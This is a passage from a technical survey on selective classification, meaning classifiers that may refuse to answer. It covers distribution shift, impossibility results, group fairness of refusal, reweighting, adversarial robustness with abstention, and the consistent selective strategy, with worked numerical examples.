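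The proof uses two labelling rules that agree on every input the training distribution can produce and disagree on every input the test distribution can produce. The learner sees the same data whichever rule is true, so it behaves the same way. Each test label it gives is wrong under exactly one of the rules, so its two error rates add up to 100%. At least one of them must be 50% or more, and the adversary picks the rule for which this happens more often. For example, the rules could be cut-offs of 0.485 and 0.50, with every test input at 0.49 and no training input between the cut-offs.

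Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift is still not enough for the learner to succeed if we also assume that some rule in the hypothesis class has a low error on both distributions. The same is true if we instead assume that the two distributions give similar probabilities to every region where two rules in the class disagree.

The example for the second result places negatively labeled training inputs at odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, and positively labeled test inputs at even multiples. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each, so the distributions can barely be distinguished using cut-offs. But they have no inputs in common, and the training labels are no guide to the test labels.

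The two added assumptions are sufficient together, without assuming covariate shift. The paper therefore calls that popular assumption "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting.

Requiring the two distributions to cover the same inputs doesn't help much either. An adversary can give a tiny probability to each input that would otherwise be missing from training, and a sample of realistic size will still contain almost none of them. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, and even if some rule in a small class makes no errors on the test task.

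A classifier's error can't grow much between training and testing if one rule labels every input correctly and no input is much more common in testing than in training. If no input is more than three times as common, for example, a classifier with 1% error on the training distribution has at most 3% error on the test distribution. Kalai and Kanade note that refusal is unnecessary under a bound of this kind. According to Goel and colleagues, any guarantee for arbitrary shifts must either assume some structure or let the classifier refuse some inputs.

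Once the learner may refuse, the covariate shift assumption matters, because it is what makes a training label informative about the same input in use. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, including the case where the relation between inputs and labels may also change without restriction. Two situations can then have identical unlabelled test inputs but different labels, and a method that sees no test labels must behave the same way in both. It follows that the only safe policy for a selective classifier would be to refuse every input, even those whose labels appeared in the training data.

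Between a fixed rule and unrestricted change, there are cases where some rule in the class is nearly right on both distributions. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a guarantee for these. (The title refers to Chow parameters, which are averages involving a classifier's outputs, and not to Chow's refusal rule.) Their learner may falsely refuse a share η of training inputs. Its joint error on the test distribution is then at most

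λ_test + (λ_train + b)/η + ε

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the rule that minimizes their sum, b is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and ε is a small allowance the designer chooses. Suppose λ_train and b are both 0.1% and λ_test is zero. If the designer accepts 5% false refusals, the bound is 4% plus ε. So errors on one training input in a thousand can greatly weaken the guarantee.

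Some of that loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues give examples in which either the error or the false refusal rate must be at least on the order of √λ_train, which is about 3% here, ignoring constants.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analyses put too much weight on cases that are hard but rare. They propose averaging instead over a prior that gives a probability to each combination of training distribution, test distribution and labelling rule. The best learner updates this prior on the data and gives each test input its most probable label. Dong and colleagues don't consider refusal, but if refusing carries a penalty, the learner can simply apply Chow's rule to the updated probabilities.

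The cut-off example shows what averaging can gain. Suppose test inputs are spread evenly, c = 0.25, and the true cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.48 and 0.52. The minimax rule refuses the whole gap from 0.48 to 0.52, while the Bayesian rule refuses only the middle half, from 0.49 to 0.51, where either label has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

| Rule | Average loss over cut-offs | Largest loss for any cut-off |
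|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0.50 and never refuse | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Refuse from 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| Refuse the whole gap | 0.010 | 0.010 |

On average, the Bayesian loses a quarter less than the minimax rule. But if every test input is 0.485 and the true cut-off is 0.482, the Bayesian labels every input negative and is wrong each time.

Excess caution can reduce coverage much more than this. A learner that demands certainty refuses every input whose label the training data don't determine. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for linear classifiers, which separate the two labels with a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions, there is a distribution on which such a learner must refuse every input, even though training and test inputs both come from that distribution. An ordinary classifier trained on enough of the same data would have a low error.

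Kalai and Kanade acknowledge this problem, but their results suggest that the fault lies in demanding certainty. If the learner instead minimises its worst-case loss with a price on each refusal, its expected loss is at most

c × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples and also of test inputs. At the distance of 0.3 in the earlier clinic example, the first term is 0.075 if c = 0.25. If P and Q are the same, the first term is zero, and the second is of the same order as the usual bound for a classifier that never refuses, up to logarithmic factors.

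They prove a similar bound for an adversary who alters test inputs, with the share of altered inputs in place of the distance, so that term is also zero if nobody alters anything. These bounds are a good answer to the complaint that the adversary may not exist, at least when a batch of test inputs is available and some rule in the class is always right. But the minimax learner can still do worse than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, as it does in the cut-off example.

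An accurate prior would be hard to get for a content filter, because spammers react to the filter. An image that is rare today may be common next week because the filter misclassifies it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite research that found people getting explicit images past detectors with crude tricks, such as overlaying a large coloured rectangle.

Averaging over possible distributions is easier to justify in a hospital, because patients don't choose their lung scans to fool a classifier. But the designer still has to specify a prior that covers the shifts that will matter, and few people in 2018 would have thought to include COVID-19.

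## Known groups, bounded shifts and small perturbations

A designer who finds it too pessimistic to allow every possible test distribution, but has no prior to average over, can restrict the adversary. The adversary might be allowed only to change the proportions of known patient groups, to pick a distribution close to P, or to alter each input slightly. The system can then answer more inputs, but its guarantee no longer covers other kinds of change.

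### When refusal hurts a minority

When only the mix of groups can change, the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest selective risk, because the selective risk on any mix is a weighted average of the groups' selective risks. A confidence threshold that lowers the average selective risk can raise it for that group.

Suppose 90% of a system's inputs come from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. The system is confident about 80% of the majority's inputs, and it gets 98% of those and 70% of the rest right. It is confident about 40% of the minority's inputs, and it gets 60% of those and 70% of the rest right. The designer makes it refuse whenever it is not confident.

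| | Accuracy without refusal | Coverage with refusal | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 92.4% | 80% | 98.0% |
| Minority | 66.0% | 40% | 60.0% |
| Everyone | 89.8% | 76% | 96.0% |

Overall accuracy rises by about six percentage points, while accuracy on the minority falls by six. The minority makes up only 5% of the answered inputs, so this drop barely affects the average, yet the minority accounts for more than half of the remaining errors. Joint error within the minority falls from 34% to 16%, so its members receive fewer wrong answers in total, but they also receive far fewer answers, and a smaller share of those are correct.

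In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues looked for this effect in five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The other tasks were to recognise water birds and the hair colour of celebrities in photographs, identify toxic comments, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers split each dataset into groups by label and cue, trained ordinary networks, and had them refuse inputs with low softmax confidence.

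Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as coverage fell. Accuracy in the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any refusals, improved consistently only on the sentence pairs. It rose there from 65% to 75% as overall coverage dropped to half, while the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. On the X-rays, birds and comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell, and on the celebrity photographs it fell steadily.

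Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the confidence score, made negative when the answer is wrong. A threshold of τ refuses every input with a margin between −τ and τ. This leaves the two tails of the distribution, and accuracy is the right tail's share of the remaining answers. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, raising τ increases accuracy because the left tail shrinks proportionally faster; if the curve is centred below zero, accuracy falls. They prove this for a broad family of symmetric distributions, in which whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether the group's accuracy without refusal is above or below one half.

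The worst group in the celebrity photographs had an accuracy below 50% before any refusals, as the theory would suggest. The minority in the example starts at 66%, but its accuracy still falls when the classifier refuses, because its margins are asymmetric, with too many confident mistakes. The worst groups in the bird and X-ray data were also more than 50% accurate before refusals, but their margins were skewed towards confident mistakes.

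Even when refusal helps every group, it may help the worst one least. Jones and colleagues compare classifiers with a hypothetical system that has the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, but drawn at random without regard to group. In the example, this system would be 84% accurate on the minority, instead of 60%. The real classifiers were also much less accurate in their worst groups than the hypothetical system would be.

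The most effective remedy they tried was training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average over all examples. Networks trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before refusing any inputs, and refusing more inputs then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group too. The method requires group labels for the training examples but not for new inputs.

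### Limiting refusals in each group

A separate risk limit for each group would protect the minority from bad answers, but the system might have to refuse all of the minority's inputs to meet it. With an 8% limit, the system in the example would have to do so, because it is wrong on at least 30% of the minority inputs where it is confident and at least 30% of those where it is less confident.

Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, therefore limit refusals as well. Their "multigroup selective classifier" has to meet two conditions for a small ε:

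- Joint error over the whole population is at most ε.
- For every group, the share of all inputs that belong to the group and that the classifier refuses is at most ε above the share for that group's benchmark.

Each group's benchmark is a pair of rules from the hypothesis class, one with no false positives and one with no false negatives. The pair answers only where the rules agree, so it is never wrong. Of all such pairs, the benchmark is the one that refuses least in that group. The groups may overlap, and a single classifier has to do as well in each group as that group's benchmark.

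Casacuberta and Kanade build their classifier from a predictor h that estimates the probability of a positive label. The classifier answers "negative" if h(x) is at most ε, "positive" if it is at least 1 − ε, and refuses in between. To keep the answers accurate, the predictor must be calibrated, meaning that about a fraction p of the inputs with score p are positive. It must also be multiaccurate, meaning that for every group and every rule in the class, its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out over the group members that the rule labels positive. If a benchmark's rule has no false positives, every group member it labels positive is truly positive. So h must average close to 1 over those members, and the classifier answers on most of them.

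The guarantee is weak for small groups because both conditions limit shares of the whole population. With a 10% minority and ε at 1%, the classifier may refuse 10 percentage points more of the minority than the benchmark does. All of its errors may also fall in the minority, which would make the joint error there 10%. Reducing that error to 1% requires an ε of 0.1%, and the construction then needs a predictor that is calibrated and multiaccurate to within ε²/8, or about one part in eight million.

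Noisy labels can also make the limit on refusals useless. If some inputs of every kind have a negative label, the only rule without false positives never predicts "positive". If some inputs of every kind also have a positive label, the benchmark refuses everything, and the classifier may too. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their methods only on synthetic data.

### Reweighting labelled cases

A designer who knows how the inputs have changed can use labelled cases from P in place of labelled cases from Q. The density ratio w(x) is the density of x under Q divided by its density under P. In the earlier clinic example, where children went from 10% of patients to 40%, w is 4 for a child and 2/3 for an adult. Under covariate shift, weighting each labelled case by w(x) gives an estimate of the system's performance on the new patients.

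Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases. The system answers 50 of the 100 children, 5 of them wrongly, and 810 of the 900 adults, 27 of them wrongly. Its coverage is 86% and its selective risk is 32/860, or 3.7%. If each child is weighted by 4 and each adult by 2/3, the answers count as 50 × 4 + 810 × 2/3 = 740 and the errors as 5 × 4 + 27 × 2/3 = 38. So on the new patients, coverage is 74% and selective risk is 38/740, or 5.1%.

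The weighted estimates are less precise because they depend heavily on a few children. The effective sample size, a common measure of the information left after weighting, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 500, so weighting has in effect halved the labelled data.

Conformal methods can use the same weights. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) computes a score for each new case from the weighted losses on the labelled cases. Under Q, the expected product of this score and the new case's loss is at most 1, so a system that answers only when the score is at least 1/α has an expected joint error of at most α.

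A system can meet such a limit by answering almost nothing. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) add a minimum coverage requirement. Their procedure certifies a threshold only if it can establish that selective risk on Q is at most α and coverage on Q is at least β. It estimates risk from n labelled cases drawn from P, and coverage from m unlabelled inputs drawn from Q.

The amount of data this takes depends on the slack s, the gap between the floor and the highest coverage possible at that risk. If the weights are known exactly, then leaving out constants and logarithms, it takes about

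n = β/(κs)² and m = β/s²

where κ is how far the conditional error on the last inputs worth answering exceeds α. In the example with three types of input, the highest coverage at an 8% limit was 75%, and the last inputs answered had an error rate of 20%, so κ is 0.12. Certifying a floor of 70% would take on the order of 19,000 labelled cases but only about 280 unlabelled ones.

In practice, the designer usually has to estimate the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that if all we know about the density ratio is that it never exceeds some bound of 2 or more, no procedure can reliably certify both limits in every case where they are achievable, however much data it has. They avoid this problem by assuming the designer can divide the inputs into a fixed set of cells within which the ratio is constant, as with the clinic's children and adults.

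Even then, the procedure certified a threshold in only 8 of 1,024 synthetic settings when it had to estimate the weights, compared with 583 when it had the true weights. It never certified a threshold that broke a limit. A simpler plug-in method without the guarantee broke the limits in 662 settings, according to a statistical test that corrects for the number of settings. When the researchers moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the procedure certified no threshold.

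### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Before any inputs from Q arrive, the designer cannot use weighting but can ask for a guarantee over every distribution within some distance of P. Even a careful attempt to reproduce P may produce a shift. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure and found that the accuracy of published models dropped by more than 11%.

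Cauchois and colleagues measure distance with an f-divergence, which averages a function of the density ratio between the two distributions. One choice is half the average of (w − 1)² under P, a version of the chi-squared divergence. The clinic's shift has a divergence of ½ × (0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (1/3)²) = 0.5. If an event has probability p under P, the highest probability it can have under any distribution within divergence ρ is

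p + √(2ρp(1 − p))

or 1 if this is larger. They use this to produce lists of possible labels that contain the right one often enough under every distribution in the set. (They call this frequency "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of inputs answered.) For lists that must be right 95% of the time for any shift up to 0.5, the designer has to aim for about 99.8% on P.

The same formula applies to joint error, since "answered and wrong" is also an event. A system with a joint error of 1% on P could reach almost 11% at a divergence of 0.5. To guarantee at most 5% at that divergence, it needs a joint error of about 0.23% on P.

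In the three-type example, this would greatly reduce coverage. The inputs easiest to label make up 60% of the total, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. If only P mattered, the system could answer all of these and some harder ones, covering 70% of inputs with a joint error of 5%. To bring the joint error down to 0.23%, it would have to answer fewer than 5% of inputs.

Most of this loss comes from allowing the labels to change too. The divergence covers the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the adversary can make the system's mistakes more common without making similar inputs more common. Under covariate shift, answering only the easiest type would keep joint error at or below 5% for every Q, while still answering 60% of inputs from P. A designer who is confident that the labelling rule will stay the same should therefore use that knowledge. The designer must also choose ρ, and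 Cauchois and colleagues describe their own method for estimating a plausible amount of shift as heuristic.

### No guarantee for every single input

A patient may want to know the risk for their own scan, not for a group or a population. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) notes that no method can use a finite sample to guarantee its stated reliability at every input. This is because a sample contains almost no information about any one input unless we assume something about how labels vary.

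A learner trained on 10,000 scans would have to refuse almost every new scan if its chance of a wrong answer on each one could not exceed 1%, however the scans were labelled. Suppose a scan x lies in a tiny region that contains one in 100 million scans. As in Ben-David and colleagues' proof, we can compare two worlds that are identical except that scans in this region are abnormal in one and normal in the other. The training set has at most a 0.01% chance of including any scan from the region, so the learner can almost never tell the worlds apart, and any answer it gives at x is wrong in one of them. To keep its chance of a wrong answer at x within 1% in both worlds, it can answer only about 2% of the time. The same argument works for nearly every other scan.

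The argument does not apply to inputs common enough to appear many times in the training data, or to reasonably large groups. It also fails if the designer can assume that labels come from a limited hypothesis class, because distant examples may then determine the label at x. Without such an assumption, a hospital can estimate the average risk for a group such as women over 60, but cannot certify that every scan it accepts has a risk below 8%.

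### How refusal scores hold up under shift

Confidence scores have no guarantee under shift, but they may still rank inputs well enough to be useful. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, consider ordinary inputs, inputs that look different but have familiar labels, and inputs whose true label is not on the classifier's list. They argue that detecting unusual inputs and refusing them is not enough, because the classifier still answers ordinary inputs it gets wrong and refuses unusual ones it would get right.

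They also show that softmax scores depend on the scale of the logits. Suppose one input's top logit is 2 above each of two others, while another input's is 1.5 above the runner-up and 10 above the third. The largest softmax probabilities are about 0.79 and 0.82, so the second input looks safer. Doubling all the logits leaves the predicted labels unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.965 and 0.953, so the first input now looks safer. The gap between the two largest logits is larger for the first input in both cases. In their experiments, scores based on such gaps were more reliable than softmax scores, including under moderate shifts.

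Heng and Soh also tested their scores on shifted inputs, and those based on likelihood ratios consistently did better than existing scores across image and language tasks. Both results concern the ranking of inputs. Liang and colleagues compare performance across all thresholds but leave open how to choose one, which is difficult without labelled cases from Q.

Lawal and colleagues show that a threshold or interval set on the training distribution can fail badly when the data shift. They compared 12 methods that predict a number and an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, using data from seven engineering problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete. On ordinary test data, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under "hard" shifts, such as concrete older than any in training, the intervals of the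 11 methods that always give one contained it between 40% and 75% of the time on average. Ensembles of models still ranked their errors correctly but underestimated their size, so refusing the least certain cases would still help, but the old threshold would accept too many cases.

The twelfth method uses density-ratio weights and refuses when the labelled cases cannot support a finite interval. Under hard shift, it refused 85% of cases on average. When it answered, its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but only 67% of the time on the concrete data. Giving it the exact weights did not reduce refusals, because the small effective sample size caused them. Tuning the methods on the original data did not help either, because gains from tuning had almost no correlation with gains under hard shift.

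### Small perturbations

The last restricted adversary takes an ordinary input x and submits an altered version within distance ε of it, where distance might be the largest change to any pixel. The changes are too small to affect the true label. A classifier that always answers is robust on x if it labels every such version correctly. A classifier that may refuse only has to label x itself correctly and, for each altered version, either label it correctly or refuse.

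Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this option is worth at most a factor of two in distance, if we ignore computing time. Given a classifier that is robust with refusal up to distance ε, the proof constructs one that never refuses and is robust up to ε/2. It handles an altered input as follows:

1. Run the original classifier, and if it answers, give the same answer.
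2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the original classifier does answer, and give that answer.

If the original classifier is robust on x, the search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the classifier answers it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the original classifier never gives a wrong answer that close to x. So the new classifier's error rate under attack is no higher than the original's.

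Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 without refusing can be made robust up to ε by having it refuse whenever some input within ε/2 would get a different label. However, its accuracy on unaltered inputs may fall to the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Both constructions involve searches that are infeasible for large neural networks, so refusal may still save a lot of computing time. But neither needs more training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are currently limited by data. A claim to detect attacks at distance ε should therefore surprise us as much as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2.

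By this test, 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75%, counting refusals of altered images as successes. The classifier it implied would also have 75% accuracy, but the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr attributes such claims mainly to tests against fixed attacks not designed to fool the detector. Methods with proofs of robustness fit the theory much better. For example, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255, twice the distance.

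The factor of two also appears in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023), which combines refusal with access to the unlabelled test inputs. With refusal, the method's accuracy under attack at a distance of 0.6 was 96.2% of its accuracy without refusal at 0.3.

These accuracy figures can hide a large drop in coverage. If refusing an altered input counts as a success, an attacker can make the system refuse everything without lowering its score. Harmless camera noise could have the same effect. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore proposes a loss for refusals that is highest for unaltered inputs and never rises as the alteration grows. In one version, refusing an input altered by less than a set fraction of ε counts as a full error, and refusing a more heavily altered one carries no penalty. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves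 a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, no matter how the designer chooses which inputs to refuse.

### An attack that only refusal can stop

Refusal helps much more against an adversary who can make large changes but cannot choose their direction. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on a network's internal representation of an image, a list of several hundred numbers. A tiny change to the image can move this representation a long way. In the paper's simplest model, the adversary can move the representation any distance along a line whose direction is random.

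Every classifier that always answers provably has at least one vulnerable class. For almost all examples of that class, the adversary succeeds with probability close to one half or more. The classifier must label every point in the space, so in any large enough ball, some class occupies at most half the volume. From an example of that class, a random direction leads to a point with another label about half the time.

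A classifier that can refuse may leave most of the space unlabelled. Balcan and colleagues give an input the label of its nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise refuse. To cause an error, the adversary has to move the input within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, the chance of coming within τ of any given one is at most about (Cτ/r)^(k−1), where k is the number of dimensions and C is a constant. With hundreds of dimensions, this chance is negligible if τ is small enough compared with r.

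Real images are less neatly separated. On CIFAR-10, with 512 dimensions, a standard linear classifier had an error rate of 5.6% on ordinary images and 100% under attack. The nearest-neighbour rule with τ = 2 refused almost no ordinary images, but its joint error under attack was still 33.4%. When the researchers deleted training examples that were too close to an example of another class, joint error under attack fell to 4.8%, with 3.3% of ordinary images refused. These results depended heavily on the quality of the representation. With one learned without labels and the same settings, the rule had a joint error of 3.1% but refused half of all ordinary images.

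This result is compatible with Tramèr's theorem, which concerns an adversary who can move an input a limited distance in any direction. That limit lets a classifier recover the label by searching nearby. If the distance were unlimited and the classifier did not know the direction, it would have to search the whole space, which includes examples of every class.

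## Refusing wherever the consistent rules disagree

A designer who cannot limit the test distribution may still be able to assume that some rule in a known hypothesis class labels every input correctly. The learner can then refuse every input in the disagreement region, as in the fever example, and answer the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this the consistent selective strategy, because the learner answers only where all the rules consistent with the training data agree.

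Rivest and Sloan used the same idea in 1988 for a learner with a teacher. The teacher breaks a complicated definition, such as that of a tax dependant, into simple steps and gives labelled examples of one step at a time. For each step, the learner lists every simple formula that fits the examples. The finished program outputs "I don't know" if the formulas on any list disagree about the case at hand. The teacher can then see from the lists which step caused the refusal and give more examples of it.

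### Why the answers are never wrong

The true rule fits every training example, so it belongs to the version space. If all the rules in the version space give an input the same label, the true rule gives it that label too, so the classifier's answer is right.

This argument holds wherever the input comes from, so the selective risk is zero on P, on any Q, and on inputs that an adversary picks after inspecting the classifier, as long as the labelling rule stays the same. Coverage can still fall to zero. In the fever example, the learner refuses readings between 37.0 and 38.2, so if every new patient reads 37.6, it refuses them all. The designer can at least measure coverage on Q without labels, by counting refusals.

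### Why no other never-wrong strategy answers more

A learner that must never be wrong, whichever rule in the class is true, has to refuse every input x that the consistent selective strategy refuses given the same training data. The strategy refuses x because two rules in the version space disagree on it, so any answer contradicts at least one of them. Both rules fit the training data, so the learner would see the same data and give the same answer whichever of the two were true. If the true rule is one that the answer contradicts, the learner is wrong.

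El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this holds even when the adversary must use the same distribution for training and testing. The adversary gives x a small probability and divides the rest equally among the n training inputs. There is then some chance, perhaps tiny, that the learner draws exactly that training set and is later tested on x.

They also remark that thresholding a classifier's soft scores does not produce this optimal selection. Chow's rule is a threshold, but it applies when the designer knows the label probabilities. Here each input has one correct label, and the learner doesn't know which rule is true. A score from a single fitted rule can be a poor guide to whether other rules fit equally well.

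For example, suppose the class consists of all straight lines in the plane. The positive training examples are at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the fitted line is the horizontal axis. The input (0, 1) lies between the two positive examples, so any line that puts both on its positive side puts this input there too. The input (10, 3) is three times as far from the fitted line, so it has a higher score. But the line y = 0.9x also separates the training examples, and it puts (10, 3) on the negative side. The strategy answers (0, 1) and refuses (10, 3), which no threshold on distance can do.

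Scores are still useful inside the disagreement region. El-Yaniv and Wiener suggest using any existing refusal method, but answering the inputs it refuses if all the consistent rules agree on them. This adds only correct answers, and they report that it improved the usual method for linear classifiers, which is to refuse inputs close to the boundary.

### What it costs in refusals

For a class of N rules and n training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the refused share of P is at most

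(0.69N + ln(1/δ))/n

An ordinary learner that picks any consistent rule and always answers has, with the same probability, an error rate of at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ))/n

With 1,000 rules, 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, the first bound is 0.70% and the second is 0.01%. Out of 100,000 new inputs from P, the never-wrong learner may refuse up to about 700, while the ordinary one may get up to about 10 wrong. If inputs keep coming from P, these bounds suggest that refusing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 70 times as bad as a refusal. The case for refusing is stronger if the inputs may change, because an adversary could repeat one of those 10 errors indefinitely.

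The two bounds differ because their proofs must rule out different numbers of bad cases. The ordinary learner does badly only if one of N rules has a high error rate and still fits the whole sample. The never-wrong learner does badly if any set of rules with a large disagreement region fits the whole sample, and N rules form 2^N sets. Each bound grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, which is ln N for the ordinary learner and ln 2^N, or about 0.69N, for the never-wrong learner.

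El-Yaniv and Wiener show that a bound proportional to N is the best possible in general, up to constants. Their example has N rare inputs, and each rule labels exactly one of them positive, a different one for each rule. A negative example eliminates only one rule, so a never-wrong learner must refuse every rare input it hasn't seen until the positive one turns up. An ordinary learner could label all the rare inputs negative and be wrong about only one. With the same 1,000 rules and 100,000 examples, there is a distribution that gives every never-wrong learner at least a one-in-four chance of refusing at least 0.12% of inputs.

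Infinite classes need a different way of counting, which extends the earlier argument about the gap around a cut-off. Among n + 1 labelled examples drawn from P, an example is undetermined if the rules consistent with the other n disagree on its label. The average refusal rate is the average number of undetermined examples divided by n + 1. For a cut-off, at most two examples are undetermined, so this rate is at most 2/(n + 1), as before, or 0.002% with 100,000 examples.

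The star number, s, is the largest number of examples that can be undetermined at once. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) proves that, for any distribution, the refused share is at most of order (s + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The star number is 2 for cut-offs and less than N for a class of N rules. It is infinite for intervals, straight lines and rectangles, although their VC dimensions are small, so no coverage guarantee for these classes can hold for every distribution.

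### Two arcs and a bell curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener's bad distribution for straight lines spreads the inputs over two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(". The true rule is a line that passes between them. For any new input on the right-hand arc, a line just behind it, parallel to the arc's tangent at that point, separates it from every training example on that arc and groups it with the whole left-hand arc. That line fits the training data as well as the true one but labels the new input differently, so the learner must refuse. It must likewise refuse every other input it has not already seen, however many examples it has. An ordinary linear classifier trained on 100,000 examples would have an error rate of at most about 0.08% on this distribution, with 95% confidence.

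Coverage recovers when most examples are surrounded by others with the same label. The convex hull of a set of points is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. If a positive example lies inside the hull of the other positive examples, any line with those examples on its positive side also has this one there, so its label is determined. Only examples at the corners of the positive and negative hulls can have undetermined labels. Every example on the arcs is a corner, but a Gaussian cloud, which is dense in the middle and thin at the edges, has few corners.

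El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians in d dimensions, the expected number of corners grows no faster than (ln n)^(d−1). Dividing by n gives the order of the average refusal rate. With 100,000 examples and ignoring constants, that is about 0.01% in two dimensions and 0.13% in three. In ten dimensions, the bound is billions of corners, far more than the number of examples, so it guarantees nothing about the refusal rate. The coverage bound they state is even looser, with d² in the exponent. The result is encouraging for data with a handful of measurements per patient, but not for raw images.

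### Rectangles and Kivinen's negative result

Rivest and Sloan's model requires the learner to be useful under every distribution, which is impossible for some simple classes. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proves that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles in this model. The journal version, *Learning reliably and with one-sided error* (Kivinen, 1995), specifies rectangles in two or more dimensions and adds that the bounds still hold if the learner may, with low probability, produce a classifier that makes mistakes.

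Suppose a combination of two drugs is safe if each dose is within its own unknown limit, so the safe combinations form a rectangle. Every combination in the training data adds up to 100 mg and was unsafe. A new patient takes 37 mg of the first drug and 63 mg of the second. Limits of exactly 37 mg and 63 mg would make this combination safe and every other 100 mg combination unsafe, because each of those has more of one drug. The learner must therefore refuse any 100 mg combination it has not seen, even after a million examples.

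As with lines, the classifier refuses less under a more favorable distribution. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) quotes a bound for rectangles when the d measurements vary independently and at least a share λ of inputs is positive. With probability at least 1 − δ, a subset of at most (8d/λ) ln(8d/δ) examples determines the version space. For two measurements, 10% positives and δ = 5%, that is about 920 examples, however large the sample is. The refused share therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

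Another remedy is to ask the labeller for more than labels. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) describes learners that do this and are never wrong. For linear classifiers, these richer questions made efficient learning possible in two dimensions, and later in any number of dimensions under suitable assumptions about the distribution.

### Two tests for each input

A learner can't list infinitely many rules, but it only needs to know whether they agree on the input at hand. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener's procedure is:

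1. Add the new input to the training set with a positive label, and test whether a linear boundary separates the two classes.
2. Do the same with a negative label.
3. If both tests succeed, refuse. If only one does, give the label that worked.

When both tests succeed, two consistent rules disagree on the input. When only one succeeds, every consistent rule gives the input that test's label. The procedure therefore implements the strategy exactly.

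The method needs no training, but each answer takes a lot of computation. The separability test that El-Yaniv and Wiener cite takes time of order nr³ in the worst case, where r is at most d + 1. With 100,000 examples and ten measurements, each test takes about 130 million steps. An ordinary linear classifier needs ten multiplications to label an input.

### Between never wrong and always answering

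If the never-wrong strategy refuses too often, the designer can let it guess sometimes. El-Yaniv and Wiener's "controllable" version picks one consistent rule, always answers where all the consistent rules agree, and answers elsewhere with probability α. It is never wrong at α = 0 and always answers at α = 1. Errors occur only where the rules disagree, so the joint error is α times the chosen rule's error rate. In the example with 1,000 rules, setting α to ½ would halve both bounds, to 0.35% refusals and 0.005% joint error.

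This also gives a weak guarantee under distribution shift. For any Q, the joint error is at most α, because the classifier answers each doubtful input with probability only α. But if Q is supported only on inputs the chosen rule gets wrong, every answer is wrong.

Refusing very few inputs gives limited protection against errors, even without a distribution shift. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some distributions, a learner that refuses less than about d/(16n) of inputs may still have a selective risk of at least about d/(16n), where d is now the VC dimension.

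### When no rule in the class is perfect

With noisy labels, the true rule may not fit the sample, or may not be in the class. Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore aim for a pointwise-competitive classifier, meaning that whenever it answers, it gives the same label as the rule in the class with the lowest error rate on P. It can therefore be wrong only where that rule is also wrong.

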